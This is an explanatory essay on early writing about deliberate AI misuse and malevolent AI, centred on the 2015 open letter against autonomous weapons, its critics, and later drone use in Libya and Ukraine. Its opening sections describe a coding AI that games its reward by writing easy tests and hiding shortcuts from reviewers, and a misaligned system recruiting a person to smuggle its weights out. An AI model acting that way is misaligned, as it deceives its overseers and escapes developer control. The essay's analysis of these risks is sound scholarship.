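# Early catalogues of intentional AI misuse and deliberately malevolent AI, 2015–2018

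## What counts as misuse, accident and malevolent design

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things commonly thought to need intelligence, such as recognising a face or steering a car. It can hurt people by accident or because somebody wants it to. Until the mid-2010s, most writing on AI risk dealt with accidents. Between 2015 and 2018, a small number of researchers turned to deliberate harm. They listed what criminals, terrorists, armies and governments might do with AI, and also considered the stranger possibility that somebody would deliberately build a machine hostile to people.

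These researchers never settled on a vocabulary. Here, "misuse" or "malicious use" means that a person or organisation deliberately uses or subverts an AI system to harm others, which covers cases with very little in common.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a survey by 26 authors of how people might turn AI against each other, points out that a self-flying drone that delivers parcels need not differ much in its capabilities from one that delivers explosives. When someone sends explosives by parcel drone, only the sender acts with malice. The sender does not have to tamper with the drone, which flies to the address entered, just as its maker intended.

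Sometimes an attacker fools an AI system without controlling it. The same authors imagine a self-driving car and an image of a stop sign with a few carefully chosen pixels changed. A person still sees a stop sign, but the car's software may classify it as something else, and the car may drive on. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. The car's maker and passenger both mean well, and the car is still meant to drive safely.

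Malevolent AI is an AI system that somebody has built or altered to have harmful goals of its own. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) quotes the philosopher John Searle, who found it easy to imagine a person programming robots "to kill every recognizable human in sight". Such robots would carry on after the police arrested their programmer, whereas a drone that needs a person to launch it would stay on the ground if that person were arrested.

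Subversion can produce a malevolent AI too, so the categories overlap. Yampolskiy imagines a hacker who changes a plus to a minus in a medical system's fitness function, the formula it uses to score its results. If the system was maximizing a score that falls with every case of cancer, it now minimizes that score by causing as many cases as it can, just as skilfully as before. This tampering happens post-deployment, once the system is in use. A programmer who sabotages the code during development does the same damage pre-deployment.

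### Accident and misalignment

An accident is harm from an AI system that neither its designers nor its users intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid. The agent doesn't know that one transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out.

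Misalignment, in which a system pursues goals other than those its designers or users intended, is one source of accidents. Shah and colleagues describe a system that writes code and earns rewards based on how many of its proposed changes go into use. It learns to get changes accepted, which is not quite the same as writing good code, so it writes tests that are easy to pass and takes shortcuts where human reviewers are unlikely to notice. Unlike the grid agent, which had the right goal but lacked a fact, the coding system had the wrong goal. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a similar distinction between misalignment and "pure malfunction", which it treats as two kinds of malfunction.

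A misaligned system need not be hostile to people. *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016), a paper on how someone might create a malevolent AI, defines an "unfriendly" AI as one whose effect on humanity would be negative, and says it can be neutral to human needs. In the strict sense, an AI is malevolent only if someone intended the harm. Both of Yampolskiy's papers use the word more loosely. Pistono and Yampolskiy write that a system can "become malevolent" through a programming mistake or a hardware failure, and the 2015 taxonomy's category of mistakes includes the "malevolent" system that might result from copying an unvetted person's brain into a computer. Readers of the originals therefore have to check whether each use of the word implies intent.

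Better alignment would mostly not protect people against misuse, because a system that grants a user's harmful request has done what the user intended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that correct instruction-following cannot prevent harm when the instruction itself is harmful, so safeguards have to limit who gets access and what help they get. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) go further and argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think methods that avoid this are possible in principle. A machine that reliably obeys people will also obey bad people. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. Shah and colleagues give the case of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, out of the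 company that built it.

All of these definitions depend on intention, which is a weakness. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), almost any bad result can be called "unintended" afterwards unless someone specifies the relevant intention independently of the outcome. Harm alone also doesn't show which category a case belongs to, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may never cause any.

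Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes on purpose "against the intent of the developer", and they also define misalignment by reference to what the developer intended. Neither definition covers a developer who wants the harm. Shah and colleagues do state that their risk areas are not exhaustive, and a company writing about its own products has little reason to plan for its own malice. Still, Yampolskiy worried most about malicious designers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) allows for them by separating AI systems that somebody designed or instructed to actively undermine human control from those that do so without such design or instruction.

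Some writers also use "misuse" for harm that nobody intends, which counts as an accident under the definitions given here. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) includes the case of a person who relies on wrong medical advice from a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues refer in passing to "unintentional forms of AI misuse such as algorithmic bias".

### Malicious from whose point of view?

Brundage and colleagues define malicious use "loosely", to include all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". They consider only cases in which an individual or organisation deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. This excludes mass unemployment and races between well-meaning developers who cut corners on safety. They also describe the outcomes they study as harmful "from the victim's point of view", a sensible qualification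 because many attackers think themselves justified.

Under the 2018 definition, a state that uses facial recognition on its street cameras to find and detain dissidents is using AI maliciously, even if its parliament properly passed a law allowing it. The state intends to compromise the security of particular individuals, who experience this as harm, and the definition contains no exception for lawful conduct. Brundage and colleagues accept this result, since they include state surveillance to suppress dissent among their scenarios. In one, an invented office worker named Avinash posts angry rants about corruption and orders materials for a protest sign. The police come for him at work because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him as a potential threat.

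The definition is harder to apply when the same cameras identify a man on his way to bomb a railway station. The police intend to compromise his security too, and from his point of view the arrest is a harm. Calling the dissident a victim but not the bomber requires a prior judgement about which of them is in the right, and the definition provides no basis for making it. Avinash's case is also less clear than it looks, because he had bought smoke bombs to let off in a public park, and his government could claim to be protecting the security of "a society", which the definition also includes. Brundage and colleagues more or less concede the point. They write that surveillance tools can "catch terrorists or oppress ordinary citizens", that the difference between legitimate and illegitimate use may be one of degree or of safeguards, and that a reader could bring various views of malice to their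 text.

Yampolskiy runs into the same difficulty with malevolent AI. He writes that if the Islamic State built an AI to enforce Sharia law and it worked perfectly, the West might consider it malevolent, and the Islamic State might think the same of a Western AI that enforced liberal democracy. He also asks how to tell a malevolent AI from a merely more effective weapon, but doesn't answer.

The victim's point of view is probably more useful for choosing which cases to examine than for judging them. Its main advantage is that it includes cases involving governments. A test of legality would almost never count a state's domestic use of AI as misuse, because the state writes its own laws. A test of the developer's intent would also miss cases in which a firm built a camera system for a government that then used it as the firm intended.

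### Dual use and information hazards

Cameras that can serve either purpose are an example of dual use, which means that a technology or finding can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Another example is software that searches other software for security flaws, which defenders use to find and patch flaws and attackers use to find and exploit them. Brundage and colleagues call AI dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is", and they doubt that researchers can simply avoid producing work that someone could put to harmful use. Safety research can be dual-use too. *Position* (2026), an essay on alignment and censorship, describes alignment methods as tools that can serve any purpose. Developers use them to stop a model from spreading hate speech, but a malicious actor who got to choose the values could use the same methods for censorship and manipulation.

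"Information hazard" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as details of a security flaw that the manufacturer has not yet fixed. Dual use is a property of the thing itself, whereas an information hazard comes from telling people about it. A catalogue of possible attacks can itself create this hazard, and Pistono and Yampolskiy say they left out any details that would be useful to malefactors, not obvious and not quickly fixable.

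Both of Yampolskiy's papers also borrow a narrower phrase from Bostrom's typology, "artificial intelligence hazard", for computer-related risks that come mainly from how clever a program is rather than from the machinery it initially controls. A program that had only an internet connection and talked people into doing its work would qualify, but a factory robot that crushed a worker's hand would not.

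### The orthogonality thesis

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from 2012, a machine could in principle be both extremely intelligent and thoroughly bad. In the wording that *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) quotes, "more or less any" level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any" final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The thesis is the standard reply to the objection, sometimes raised, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would notice that its goal was pointless or wrong and drop it.

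*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* takes the repeated "more or less" in Bostrom's statement of the thesis as a sign that it describes what we should typically expect to be possible and is not an infallible principle. The paper also distinguishes a strong version, on which more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak version, on which each such pairing is possible in at least one environment. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes another passage in which Bostrom holds the thesis only "with some caveats". Pistono and Yampolskiy write, without caveats, that an AI system can have any combination of intelligence and goals, and they picture an off-the-shelf superintelligence that comes with the instruction to "just add your own goals".

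According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), good goals will not emerge automatically as a system gets smarter, so well-meaning designers cannot rely on greater intelligence to produce them. Bad goals will not automatically go away either, which helps malicious designers.

Not everyone accepts the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. One objection comes from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a superintelligent AI that revises its final goal over time. If the orthogonality thesis holds, the AI could settle on almost any goal. If there is one true morality and a superintelligence would find and adopt it, the AI would always settle on the same moral goal, even if its designer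 had intended it to be malevolent. The truth could also lie in between, with a limited set of goals on which the AI could settle. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues instead that intelligence and values are inseparable. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in. On this account, scenarios in which a superintelligence turns the Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic.

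Neither objection does much to rule out malevolent design. The worry requires only that some harmful goals be compatible with enough intelligence to be dangerous, not that every goal be compatible with every level of intelligence. Clever, cruel people show that this is possible. An intelligence whose values grew out of its own survival might be worse for humans than one without such values. The moral realist's objection is stronger, but only for machines far beyond human ability, and only if knowing what is right is enough to make a machine do it. Neither objection applies to ordinary misuse, because a drone can carry a bomb without having final goals of its own.

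### The four main documents

The oldest of the four is the open letter on autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. AI and robotics researchers published it in July 2015 through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for governments that could agree to a ban and colleagues who might otherwise build the weapons. Later that year, Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, published his taxonomy to persuade other AI safety researchers that intentional malevolent design was the most important problem in their field. In 2016 he and Federico Pistono, an independent researcher, wrote *Unethical Research* for computer scientists, mathematicians and security experts interested in AI safety. Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute funded part of Yampolskiy's work on both papers. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out in February 2018,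 a year after a workshop in Oxford that brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Brundage and 25 co-authors, including Yampolskiy, addressed their recommendations to policymakers and to the researchers and engineers who build AI.

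## The 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons and its critics

In February 2013 Human Rights Watch asked Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, to support a new campaign against "killer robots". Campaigners then worried a good deal about accidents, such as a robot shooting a child who was playing with a toy gun. Russell (2022) has since called this focus a strategic mistake. He worried more about weapons that worked as intended, such as a swarm of small drones instructed to kill every male aged 12 to 60 in a city.

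In April 2015 Stuart Russell spoke in Geneva to governments meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. He doubted that moral arguments would sway the governments that mattered, so he appealed to their self-interest. He said that a lethal quadcopter without a human operator could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish and still kill at close range with three grams of explosive, and that a shipping container could hold a million of them. By his own account, the talk was popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not with the Americans or the British. Supporters of a treaty decided that they would need more than slide presentations to make their case.

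The open letter was Russell's idea, according to an NPR report carried by GBH (2015). The Future of Life Institute hosted the text and verified the signatures, and its co-founder Max Tegmark, a physicist, handled the administration. Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced the letter on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires.

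More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people signed the letter almost at once, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). By 15 January 2016, 3,037 researchers and over 17,000 others had signed, according to an update to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). The signatories included Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, 21 of his staff, and more than 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations. The press wrote mostly about Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

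The number of signatures shows that a ban had wide support in the field, but not how wide, because nobody counted the researchers who read the letter and declined to sign. The most detailed critique of the letter is *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (2018), in which Ganascia, Tessier and Powers object that it cannot represent all AI researchers and does not identify which signatories wrote it.

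### The argument, premise by premise

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) is four paragraphs long. With its argument set out in numbered steps, the signatories claim that:

1. Autonomous weapons select and engage targets without human intervention. Armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet set criteria would count. Cruise missiles would not, and neither would remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions.
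2. Deploying such weapons is feasible "within years, not decades", in practice if not in law.
3. If any major military power pushes ahead, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
4. The weapons need no costly or rare raw materials, so all significant military powers will be able to mass-produce them cheaply. They will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
5. Sooner or later they will reach the black market, terrorists, dictators and warlords. They are ideal for assassinations, subduing populations and killing a particular ethnic group.
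6. Most chemists, biologists and physicists have supported treaties against weapons that grew out of their own sciences, and those treaties have worked. Most AI researchers likewise have no interest in building AI weapons, and fear a public backlash if others build them.

The 2015 open letter concludes that an AI arms race is a bad idea and should be prevented by "a ban on ...".

Cheap production connects the third premise, about a race between states, to the fifth, about misuse, because a weapon that armies buy by the million is hard to keep away from everybody else. The signatories don't argue that the weapons will malfunction, which had been the campaigners' early worry.

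The open letter's conclusion also depends on a ban working, but none of its premises quite states that one would. The only support is the remark about earlier treaties in the sixth premise. Most of the serious criticism in 2015 focused on this gap.

### What counts as autonomous

Two days after the letter's release, Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once backed the campaign, published a reply titled *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (Galliott, 2015). He argued that no robot can really kill without human intervention, because engineers build it and a commander decides to use it. Walsh answered in The Conversation that this was false. He pointed to the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry robot in the Korean demilitarized zone, which in its automatic mode identifies and kills people up to four kilometres away.

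That does not quite answer Galliott, since somebody also built the sentry robot and switched it on. Russell's comparison with chess is a better answer. People write the chess program and start it, but they do not choose its moves, and the game soon reaches positions nobody has seen before. Ganascia and colleagues, though they oppose the letter, describe the same change. For centuries a soldier aimed at a particular target, whereas the operator of an autonomous weapon specifies a rule in advance and the machine attacks whatever fits it.

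Some of the dispute over the letter's definition came from careless drafting. Ganascia and colleagues noticed that the definition is a shortened version of one in a 2012 Pentagon directive, which covers a weapon that "once activated" can select and engage targets without *further* intervention by an operator. The letter left out "once activated" and "further", which would have answered Galliott's objection. The Pentagon's definition also explicitly includes weapons that a human supervises and can override, which matters for the question of human control.

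Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of the computing journal Communications of the ACM, thought the whole concept vague. His example in *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons* was the killer cyborg in the film *The Terminator*. Another machine, Skynet, chooses the cyborg's victim, so by the letter's definition the cyborg is arguably not autonomous, just a missile that needs no guidance after launch. The same problem would arise with real weapons. An operator who loads one woman's photograph into a quadcopter has selected the target, but if the instruction is "men carrying rifles", the quadcopter selects it. An instruction to attack anyone on a list of 40,000 names is somewhere in between.

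A treaty can work even if its definitions are somewhat vague, and states have an interest in exaggerating that vagueness. According to a later article in Communications of the ACM, disputes over definitions mostly obscured the April 2015 talks in Geneva. The British delegation insisted that autonomy implies nearly humanlike capabilities and that anything less is merely an automated weapon. A ban under that definition would not have covered any weapon that anyone could build.

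### Feasible within years

Russell found that forecasts of when countries could develop autonomous weapons differed by more than a factor of ten. Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel peace laureates had said within 20 to 30 years, while Russell's colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Britain's Ministry of Defence thought some degree of autonomy was probably already achievable in some scenarios.

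Ganascia and colleagues sided with the sceptics for technical reasons. Existing weapons could match sensor signals against stored signatures of large objects such as tanks and radars, but could not assess what was around the target, including whether civilians were present. People cannot always tell from a photograph which children are child soldiers and which are playing at war, so nobody could assemble the labelled examples that might teach a machine the difference. International humanitarian law also requires that an attack be proportionate to its military purpose, and they saw no obvious way to turn that requirement into a formula. They thought these difficulties might delay the feared weapons indefinitely.

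In Russell's view, every component of an autonomous weapon existed by 2015. Quadcopters could fly in formation through narrow windows and regroup inside a building, and the software in self-driving cars could track pedestrians. He also argued that a weapon is in one respect easier to build than a self-driving car, because the car must not make mistakes. An army would accept a weapon that works 80% of the time, and could send three if it wanted better odds. If the three fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The gain is much smaller if they share a weakness, such as a camera that doesn't work in fog.

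The two sides were forecasting different weapons. Ganascia and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon build a weapon that obeys the laws of war. The signatories claimed only that deployment was feasible "practically if not legally", and a warlord does not need a weapon that can judge proportionality. The sceptics' argument does count against the letter's claim that autonomous weapons are ideal for killing a particular ethnic group, because such a weapon would have to recognise the group. Russell cites a UN report according to which autonomous drones hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, five years after the letter.

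### A race between states

The signatories wrote that humanity could either start an AI arms race or prevent one. Several critics answered that the race had started long before. One researcher who declined to sign wrote in The Conversation that it began in the 1940s, when Alan Turing worked on signals intelligence at Bletchley Park, and has never stopped. Vardi added that computing had been changing warfare since at least the 1991 Gulf War. The internet grew out of a Pentagon-funded network.

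This history is sound, but it doesn't show that a race in one particular kind of weapon had begun. Stephen Goose, the director of Human Rights Watch's arms division, argued for a ban in an exchange with the roboticist Ronald Arkin that Vardi's journal printed in December 2015. In the version published by Human Rights Watch (2015), Goose reports that no state at the April meeting said it was actively pursuing fully autonomous weapons, though the United States and Israel explicitly kept the option open. States do not always announce their weapons programmes, but a ban is easier to agree on before armies depend on the weapon.

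Goose also explained better than the signatories did why states might accept a ban. If one country acquires the weapons, others will feel they have to follow for their own defence. Each would prefer to be the only owner, but if all have them, none gains an advantage and all face a new danger. According to Goose, governments reasoned this way about blinding lasers in 1995. The United States and others had at first opposed a ban, but governments came to recognise that their own forces would be better off if no one had the lasers than if everyone did.

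The signatories briefly give one reason to fear an arms race: replacing soldiers with machines reduces the owner's casualties and so makes going to war easier. Evan Ackerman, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, replied in a passage quoted in Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* that this has been true ever since somebody realised they could throw a rock instead of walking over and punching their enemy, and that after half a century of cruise missiles the bar is already low. But cruise missiles cannot occupy a town, so a government that wants to hold territory still has to risk its soldiers. Machines that could do the job for them would remove that restraint.

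Other supporters of a ban raised a risk that the signatories had left out. *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a Scientific American essay by members of the campaign, warned that autonomous weapons might start or escalate a conflict without any human decision. That would be an accident in the sense used here, and it could happen even if every government involved were well-meaning.

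### Cheap weapons and the people who would get them

Ganascia and colleagues found the claims about an arms race and tomorrow's Kalashnikovs plausible separately but not together. If only major military powers can afford to develop autonomous weapons, poor countries and terrorists presumably cannot, just as nuclear weapons have remained limited to a few countries. If the weapons are cheap enough for everybody, it is hard to see why a major power has to develop them first.

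The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because a weapon can be expensive to develop but cheap to copy. An army might spend billions on software that recognises people and coordinates a swarm, and a thief could then copy that software for nothing. Ganascia and colleagues partly concede this by allowing that military powers could be the first to develop weapons that others then copy. Their stronger objection is that civilian technology companies were by then ahead of the armies. In that case, the first developer might well be a delivery company, which no arms treaty would cover.

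Ackerman used the same fact to argue that a ban was futile. Companies would keep giving quadcopters longer endurance, bigger payloads and more autonomy because everybody wants delivery drones, and armies want the same improvements. Kaplan (2015), who taught about the ethics of AI at Stanford, also argued from the letter's own premise in *Robot Weapons*, a New York Times article. If the weapons need neither advanced knowledge nor enormous resources, adversaries with different ethical standards may get them even if the law forbids it. Galliott argued more bluntly that "bad guys" don't play by the rules, citing people who have lost legs to recently laid mines as evidence.

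This is the best objection to the letter, I think most readers would agree, and Walsh did not fully answer it.

He pointed out that treaties have limited the use of even those weapons that some countries still keep, and that states have destroyed more than 40 million anti-personnel mines since the Ottawa Treaty of 1997. But those mines belonged mostly to governments, and a treaty does not bind terrorist groups. Stigma is also unlikely to deter them, because they want to be feared.

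A ban could still reduce such groups' supply of weapons. Human Rights Watch argues that once the weapons are legitimate, manufacturers will mass-produce them and they will spread worldwide. Without mass production, the black market would have far fewer to sell. A man could still strap explosives to a shop-bought quadcopter, but he could not make enough weapons to fill Russell's shipping container. So a ban that states obeyed might do a good deal to prevent massacres but little to prevent single attacks, and it would do least to stop a dictator who owns the factory.

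### Chemists, biologists and physicists

The letter's historical comparison is rather flattering to scientists. Ganascia and colleagues recall that German and French chemists developed mustard gas and phosgene during the First World War, and that revulsion at the results, not reluctance among chemists, led to the ban. Great physicists later staffed the nuclear weapons laboratories. Russell gives a counterexample from 1966, when a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson that biological weapons would become cheap weapons of mass extermination. Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, and an international convention followed. Scientists can evidently help bring about a ban, but the signatories were wrong if they meant to suggest that scientists generally refuse to build the weapons.

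Kaplan objected to the comparison for a different reason, because nobody can control gas after releasing it, whereas an AI weapon could spare noncombatants, stay inside a set area or stop on command. He imagined a land mine with a cheap camera that could distinguish children from adults and civilian cars from military vehicles. Such a mine would be better than present ones, he wrote, and the letter's ban would forbid it.

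In *Ensuring Human Control Over Military Robotics*, the Yale ethicist Wallach (2015) replied that most mines are buried, so dirt would probably cover the camera. He also thought that making mines look respectable would set back the effort to get rid of them. But he conceded Kaplan's larger point. In his view, mines and cluster bombs have strategic uses but no moral ones, while autonomous weapons offer some clear benefits. Supporters of a ban therefore have to show that the risks are greater, which the signatories had barely tried to do.

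### Could robots be more discriminating than soldiers?

Arkin argues against a ban on the grounds that people behave badly in war. In Communications of the ACM's *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, he says robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though never perfectly. A robot does not get angry, and because it need not protect itself, it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It is also less prone to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit what they see to what they expect. This was a factor when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers might even report their crimes.

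He wanted to confine such machines to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, and to wars between states, where they would encounter fewer civilians. He supported a moratorium until researchers had settled whether the humanitarian benefits were real. Goose rejected both the restrictions and the moratorium, arguing that commanders would be tempted to use the weapons elsewhere in the heat of battle. Both men, however, opposed deploying autonomous weapons for the time being.

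Walsh (2015), in *Why we should ban killer robots*, replied that researchers would need decades to learn how to build an ethical robot, and that somebody could then hack it. He also cited leaked documents suggesting that nearly nine in ten people killed by drone strikes were not the intended target, and predicted that the figure would get worse without a human in the loop. That prediction doesn't follow, because humans approved those strikes, and the figure supports Arkin's argument at least as well as Walsh's. Vice made the better reply that software able to tell civilians from combatants could advise a soldier without replacing one.

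Accuracy may be the wrong thing to argue about. Russell points out that the claim about saving civilians assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they now use drones. If, to use invented numbers, the new weapons killed half as many civilians per attack but led to three times as many attacks, civilian deaths would rise by 50%. Arkin's argument also depends on "judicious design and use". A warlord who wants to clear a valley of one ethnic group could use the same improvements in recognition to pick out his victims. Even if Arkin is right about the machines, he has answered only the worry about accidents, which the signatories hadn't raised.

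### "Offensive" and "meaningful human control"

Two qualifications in the letter's final sentence determine how much the ban would cover. The word "offensive" exempts systems such as the Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. Galliott had cited such guns as proof that the banned weapons already existed and did no harm. Walsh replied that the Phalanx was defensive and that he had nothing against it. A supersonic missile leaves no time to consult a human. The non-signatory in The Conversation suspected a political motive for the exemption, because many governments had spent billions on such defences and would never give them up.

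Walsh called the Korean sentry robot offensive, although it guards a border. Arkin listed guarding that same zone among the acceptable uses. Walsh's examples make more sense if the distinction is between weapons that attack missiles and weapons that attack people. Russell makes roughly that distinction when he excludes antimissile systems as autonomous but not lethal. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have been clearer than a ban on offensive ones, since most armies describe what they do as defence.

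The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, according to the Future of Life Institute. Nearly everybody in the debate supported it, probably because they took it to mean different things. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) ties the phrase to control over individual attacks. Arkin thought that designers could provide such control by adding an override. A machine that attacks unless somebody stops it would still count as autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. An operator watching one robot might have time to intervene, but an operator watching 500 would not, even if every override worked.

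Kaplan asked how many soldiers might die under the stricter meaning while waiting for a person to approve what a computer could do instantly. eeNews Europe reported that Russell himself worried that nobody had clearly defined "meaningful". A signatory writing in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* gave the phrase another sense. He feared that machines of greater than human intelligence would fight each other too fast for people to follow. Walsh had insisted that the letter was about stupid machines as much as clever ones, so the signatories did not all have the same kind of weapon in mind.

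### Verification

The letter contains nothing about how anyone would check compliance, which is odd given that Russell had spent more than a decade working on verification for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test because it shakes the ground, but they can't see a change of software. Russell told NPR that the Korean sentry robots had a switch between a mode in which a human approved each shot and one in which the robot fired by itself. An inspector who found such a robot in the permitted mode would not know whether someone switched it afterward.

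Checking research would be harder still. Goose wanted to ban only work on technology useful solely for fully autonomous weapons or explicitly intended for them. Hardly any AI research is useful only for weapons, so in practice inspectors would have to judge intentions. Wallach, who favoured a ban, admitted there would be "no foolproof inspection regimes".

Kaplan proposed international standards instead, with mandatory testing and controls after deployment. His proposal has the same problem, because an inspector who cannot tell whether a weapon is autonomous cannot easily tell whether its software meets a standard either. Supporters of a ban could point to blinding lasers as a precedent. Walsh observed that no arms company sells them, although the technology still exists. The example is encouraging, but forgoing a weapon that only blinds people is a small sacrifice for an army compared with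 keeping a human in every decision while suspecting that its enemy does not.

### If one of the premises is false

The letter's call for a ban does not depend on its forecast of "years, not decades". Human Rights Watch expected the weapons to take 20 to 30 years and still called for a ban. A slower timetable makes a ban less urgent and leaves more time for Arkin's research, but it also leaves more time to negotiate.

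Either danger, an arms race or misuse of the weapons, would be enough to support the letter's case for a ban. If the great powers never raced, a single country that exported the weapons could still supply dictators and, through the black market, terrorists. If the weapons turned out to be expensive, terrorists would mostly have to do without them, but the race between states would remain, as would misuse by any government rich enough to buy them. Both dangers would remain even if the letter's historical comparison were wrong about chemists.

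The argument depends on an unstated premise, that a ban would change what states build. If it would not, neither danger gets any smaller, and law-abiding armies lose whatever benefits Arkin and Kaplan hoped for. Vice remarked that the futility of a ban isn't really an argument against one, but that is true only if a futile ban does no harm. The evidence from 2015 is mixed. Earlier bans had changed what companies sold and what governments bought, including governments that broke or never joined the treaties, but nobody had tried to ban a capability that an army could add to an ordinary drone with a software update.

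Russell later helped develop a narrower proposal that fits this evidence better. In late 2019, he and other supporters of a ban met with opponents at Tegmark's house and discussed a minimum size and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. Their model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which governments renounced exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Such a rule would forbid swarms of tiny antipersonnel drones, the weapons most useful for massacres, but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and tanks. Russell considers it better than nothing, though it would allow machines to decide whom to kill, and he expects manufacturers would keep pushing for smaller and cheaper weapons.

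## What happened to autonomous weapons after the letter

More than eleven years after the letter, outsiders still find it hard to prove that any weapon has chosen and attacked a person without human intervention. A video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether a pilot or software picked the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far humans took part in a particular attack. Much of the evidence comes from armies at war, companies that sell drones and campaigners who want a treaty, all of whom have reasons to exaggerate or play down what the machines can do.

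### Libya

Russell cites a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which investigates breaches of an arms embargo, as evidence of autonomous attacks in 2020. The report described how forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating convoys. The panel classed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, as a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that it could attack without a data link to its operator. Many news outlets took this to mean that a machine had found and attacked people on its own.

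The panel wrote that combat drones or autonomous weapons had "remotely engaged" the convoys, which leaves open which of them attacked, and "remotely" rather suggests a pilot. It documented that Kargu-2s were in Libya and described what they could do, but did not state that one had attacked autonomously or that anyone had died as a result. STM, the manufacturer, said that the drone attacks only when an operator gives the order, but STM sells the drone and is the only source for this claim. Probably only the people who launched the drones know which mode they used.

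### Ukraine

Ukraine provides better evidence, because radio jamming has given its army a practical reason to want autonomy. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone over a radio link while watching video from its camera. If jamming cuts the link, the drone is lost. Terminal guidance avoids this problem by automating only the end of the flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the drone into it without a signal. Because a human selected the target, the drone falls outside the letter's definition of an autonomous weapon.

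The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Terminal guidance raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, so units that once needed eight or nine drones per target often needed only one or two. The most widely used system can follow a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, so these are estimates by people who use or sell the equipment, not results from a controlled trial.

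Automatic target recognition takes over more of the human's job by picking out possible targets. According to CSIS, its range in combat grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre, and it can identify tanks, artillery, vehicles and infantry. But CSIS concluded that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield finds, selects and engages targets by itself.

That is hard to reconcile with later accounts of the Hornet, a Ukrainian long-range drone. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reports analysts' claims that Hornets identify and track targets autonomously after Ukrainian forces launch them towards an area. Nick Brown, of the defence intelligence company Janes, said Ukraine could launch hundreds towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them". If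 he is right, the software selects individual targets within an area and of a kind chosen by a human. Brown's description doesn't make clear whether an operator still approves each strike. If none does, a Hornet used in this way would meet the letter's definition.

Some of the disagreement is only about words. One expert interviewed for the Ukrainian news report *Without GPS and constant communication* (UNN) said it was too early to talk about fully autonomous weapons. He then described a drone that an operator guides to an area, but which searches for and identifies its target on its own if contact fails. He wanted to keep the operator because a drone flying 200 kilometres alone might develop a fault and endanger civilians or its own side.

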